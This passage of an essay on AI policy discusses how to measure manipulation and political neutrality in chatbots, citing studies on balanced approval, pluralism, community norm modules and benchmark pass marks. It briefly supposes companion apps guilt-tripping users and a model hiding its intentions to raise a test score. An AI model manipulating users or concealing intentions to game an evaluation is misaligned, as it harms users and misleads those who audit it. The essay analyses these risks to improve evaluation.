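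Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, with 7,434 people in the United States. They took questions from Reddit, many of them politically charged, and generated eight answers to each. Five were different models' ordinary answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one with a paragraph from each. Participants rated how far they agreed with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. Some of the average scores were:

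| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answer was just as even as the balanced one, but both sides liked it less. The balanced answer scored best on 60% of the issues under Stray and colleagues' rule, and a worst-case rule made little difference. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 on both sides. Stray and colleagues describe this as high approval, but 0.60 is closer to neutral (0.50) than to "agree" (0.75). On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides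 of this coin".

The experiment is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer. The rule would be harder to apply to manipulation, which people may not notice. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which seems plausible, but someone may not object to flattery or to a misleading argument for what she already believes. The wording of the question also matters. Stray originally wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represented their views, not whether it was the answer they wanted. When participants judged fairness, the balanced answer did almost as well as one written for their own side. The drop in approval was larger, but still under 10% on average.

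*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor universally desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Maximum equal approval is best understood as one such approximation, since it treats the sides equally but someone still has to choose them.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also describe three ways a model itself can be pluralistic. Suppose a user asks whether Janice's father manipulated her by openly making her feel guilty about her trip.

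An Overton-pluralistic model would present all the reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.) It might explain that he was manipulative if manipulation includes any pressure that bypasses reasoning, but not if it has to be hidden. A steerable model would answer according to a conception that the user or the app's operator had chosen. A distributionally pluralistic model would give each answer as often as a population does, so if it matched the hundred people, it would say yes 20% of the time.

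The three answers suit different purposes. Janice would probably learn most from the first. A company that must follow a legal definition would want the second. The third could help a researcher simulate a survey, but it would be a strange way to advise Janice. She would get a flat "no" four times out of five and never hear about the disagreement.

They can also conflict with one another and with neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that models that cover more of the reasonable viewpoints tend to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Stray and colleagues suggest why greater coverage might not bring greater approval. Adding one group's perspective always improves coverage, but it may put another group off, and longer answers are harder to read. Developers can train for coverage in several ways. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language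 Models* (2026) describes an earlier system that combined answers from several community-specific models. The paper instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives itself.

None of these properties measures whether a model manipulates people. A model could explain every conception of manipulation perfectly and still make users feel guilty for logging off. But steerability suggests another use for a profile. If a single model could behave like A for the 55 people who hold the first conception and like B for everyone else, the average person's score would rise from 0.790 to 0.834. This would be reasonable if users chose their own settings, but if the operator of a companion app chose them, it could pick whichever conception allowed its most profitable tactics.

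### Many communities, many standards

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving communities much more control over such settings. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Because people disagree about what a good life is, it calls for systems that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs among them.

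Under these proposals, local communities or professional bodies would write their own norms as modules that sit on top of a general model. A parent might buy a homeschooling module from an educational charity, for example. Groups could copy and change a module or switch to another, and independent auditors would check whether a model upheld the module's values. Most of this is untried, as Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge. The closest precedents are consultations. In one, about a thousand representative participants helped draft principles for an Anthropic model, and the model trained on those principles showed less social bias than before and did equally well on other benchmarks.

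A shared profile could reduce a problem with local standards. If auditors check each app only against its own module, an app whose module permits guilt-trips can guilt-trip its users and still pass. Users comparing two apps would need to see both scored under the same conceptions. The people an app affects may also have had no say in its module, like the child whose parent bought the homeschooling app.

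Laukkonen and colleagues think any central attempt to define the good life will turn into paternalism or authoritarianism. That seems too strong, but even if they are right, their objection may not rule out a central standard on manipulation. They list manipulation among the harms that safety work tries to prevent, and they accept that safety work is compatible with some central control. A regulator could therefore set a minimum standard on manipulation for every app and let communities decide what else they want from an app.

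### Choosing the flattering definition

Developers might publish only the scores they like from a profile. A's developer could advertise "90% free of manipulation" and leave out the other two scores. This would be worse than the present situation in one respect, because the number would come from a respectable test.

Medical researchers are similarly tempted to report whichever outcome makes a drug look good, and many journals now require them to register their main outcome before the trial starts. An outside body could likewise publish the conceptions, instruments and scoring rules before anyone tests a model. Developers who wanted to use the benchmark's name would have to publish the model's full profile of scores, and reporters could at least find the scores an advertisement left out.

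Fixing the conceptions in advance only moves some of the pressure to an earlier stage, when companies would lobby over which ones to include. If the scores were going to be averaged, companies would also have strong reason to get a favourable conception split in two, so that it counted twice. Stray warns that an adversary could also plant false data to make a position look more widely held than it is. As with any benchmark, the builders would have to keep some cases out of the models' training data. Several conceptions are still harder to game than one. A model that learned to hide its intentions might improve its score under the first conception but not under the second, which counts covert influence whether or not anyone intended it.

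### Pass marks

A regulator who has to allow or ban a companion app can't just publish a profile of scores. But whoever measures a quantity doesn't also have to set the limit. A breathalyser measures the alcohol on a driver's breath, and countries can set different legal limits, and argue about how much risk to accept, without redesigning the device.

If a regulator requires at least 0.70 under all three conceptions, only B passes. If it requires 0.85 under the first conception alone, because it thinks deliberate deception is by far the worst kind of manipulation, only A passes. If it requires 0.70 under the first two, A and B pass and C fails. The regulator has to defend its choice, and people who disagree can see exactly which score they would have weighed differently.

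Because A and B both dominate C, they meet any minimum scores that C meets under these conceptions. So a regulator that approved C but banned B for manipulating people couldn't justify the decision with any set of pass marks on this test, and someone should ask what else had influenced it.

Measuring and deciding aren't completely separate, because builders who leave a conception off the list make it much harder for a regulator to act on it. So the people who choose the conceptions should include some who will live with the decisions, such as users of companion apps.

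### Ignorant and cruel conceptions

Some conceptions don't seem to deserve a score. A person might think that manipulation always involves lying because she has never considered any other kind. Another might think that tricking foreigners doesn't count as manipulation. Questions about the facts of each case can reveal some ignorance, and builders can ask whether people still hold their view after seeing a few counterexamples. Cruelty is harder to detect, because someone can know all the facts and still not care about foreigners.

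Including a cruel conception has a drawback even if nobody acts on its score. If C aimed most of its tricks at foreigners, it might come first under that conception. Everybody would then lose the one conclusion they shared, that A and B beat C under every conception.

One possible filter is group size. Stray and colleagues suggest a method from the theory of fair representation, which selects k positions and guarantees a place to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With three places, a group of the hundred people would need 34 members, so only the group of 55 would be guaranteed one. With five places, the minimum falls to 20 and all three groups qualify. Somebody has to choose k, and Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. The method may also guarantee a place to a cruel view if enough people hold it.

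Stray defends including such views by arguing that fairness comes from "the equal dignity of the people who hold them", not from treating the views as equally good. He adds that factions excluded from normal politics may turn to brute power. He thinks a chatbot needn't bring up the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the shape of the earth, but should give the best arguments for it when talking to a flat-earther. Stray and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases such as incitement to violence.

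This defence works better for a conversation than for a test. A chatbot can respect a man by explaining his view of foreigners accurately and then giving him reasons against it. Certifying a model as safe under his view means treating foreigners' complaints as if they might not count. Builders should therefore be willing to exclude some conceptions on moral grounds. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that when values are in fundamental conflict, designing AI becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice". Builders can at least record what they left out and why, so that others can add it back and see whether the ranking changes.

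### Counting positions and weighing arguments

Even a list of decent, well-informed conceptions may give a bad argument the same standing as a good one. In *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, andreiski, a contributor to the 2024 paper on pluralism, makes this complaint about the paper's whole approach. andreiski imagines asking a therapist whether to end a relationship and being told that one could break up or not. The answer covers every position but is useless, because a person in that situation wants reasons for and against each option.

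He also gives two arguments for free will. The first is that we directly experience ourselves as the source of our actions, so free will exists. The second is that the freedom we care about is the ability to act on our own reasons without compulsion, which we could have even if every event has a prior cause. He thinks most people would find the second argument better, though both reach the same conclusion. If so, people can evaluate an argument without first agreeing on the answer, and a method that counts only answers misses differences in the quality of the arguments.

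The procedure can take some account of quality because it collects reasons in the first step and revises conceptions in the last. Andreiski illustrates how this might work with an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. According to Euler's formula, the number of a polyhedron's vertices, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame, with a hole through it, can give 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians had to decide whether to restrict the formula or deny that the frame was a polyhedron, and in Lakatos's account they changed the proof, the formula and the concept of a polyhedron as they argued.

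Conceptions of manipulation could change in a similar way. Someone who defines manipulation as intended, covert influence might hear about a man who lies about dinner plans to get his friend to her own surprise party. They could accept that he manipulated her harmlessly, or they could add that manipulation must work against its target's interests. Either way, the builders can test the clearer conception that results. If nearly everyone who held a conception abandoned it after hearing the same counterexample, the builders would have good grounds for dropping it, even if it had been popular at first.

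Some conceptions will remain after this process, with good arguments on each side. Readers can't tell from a profile which argument is best, and I don't see how they could from a score. Publishing the reasons next to the scores would let readers judge for themselves. A reader persuaded that unintended exploitation counts as manipulation would know to look at B's 0.78 and A's 0.70 instead of the scores in the first row.
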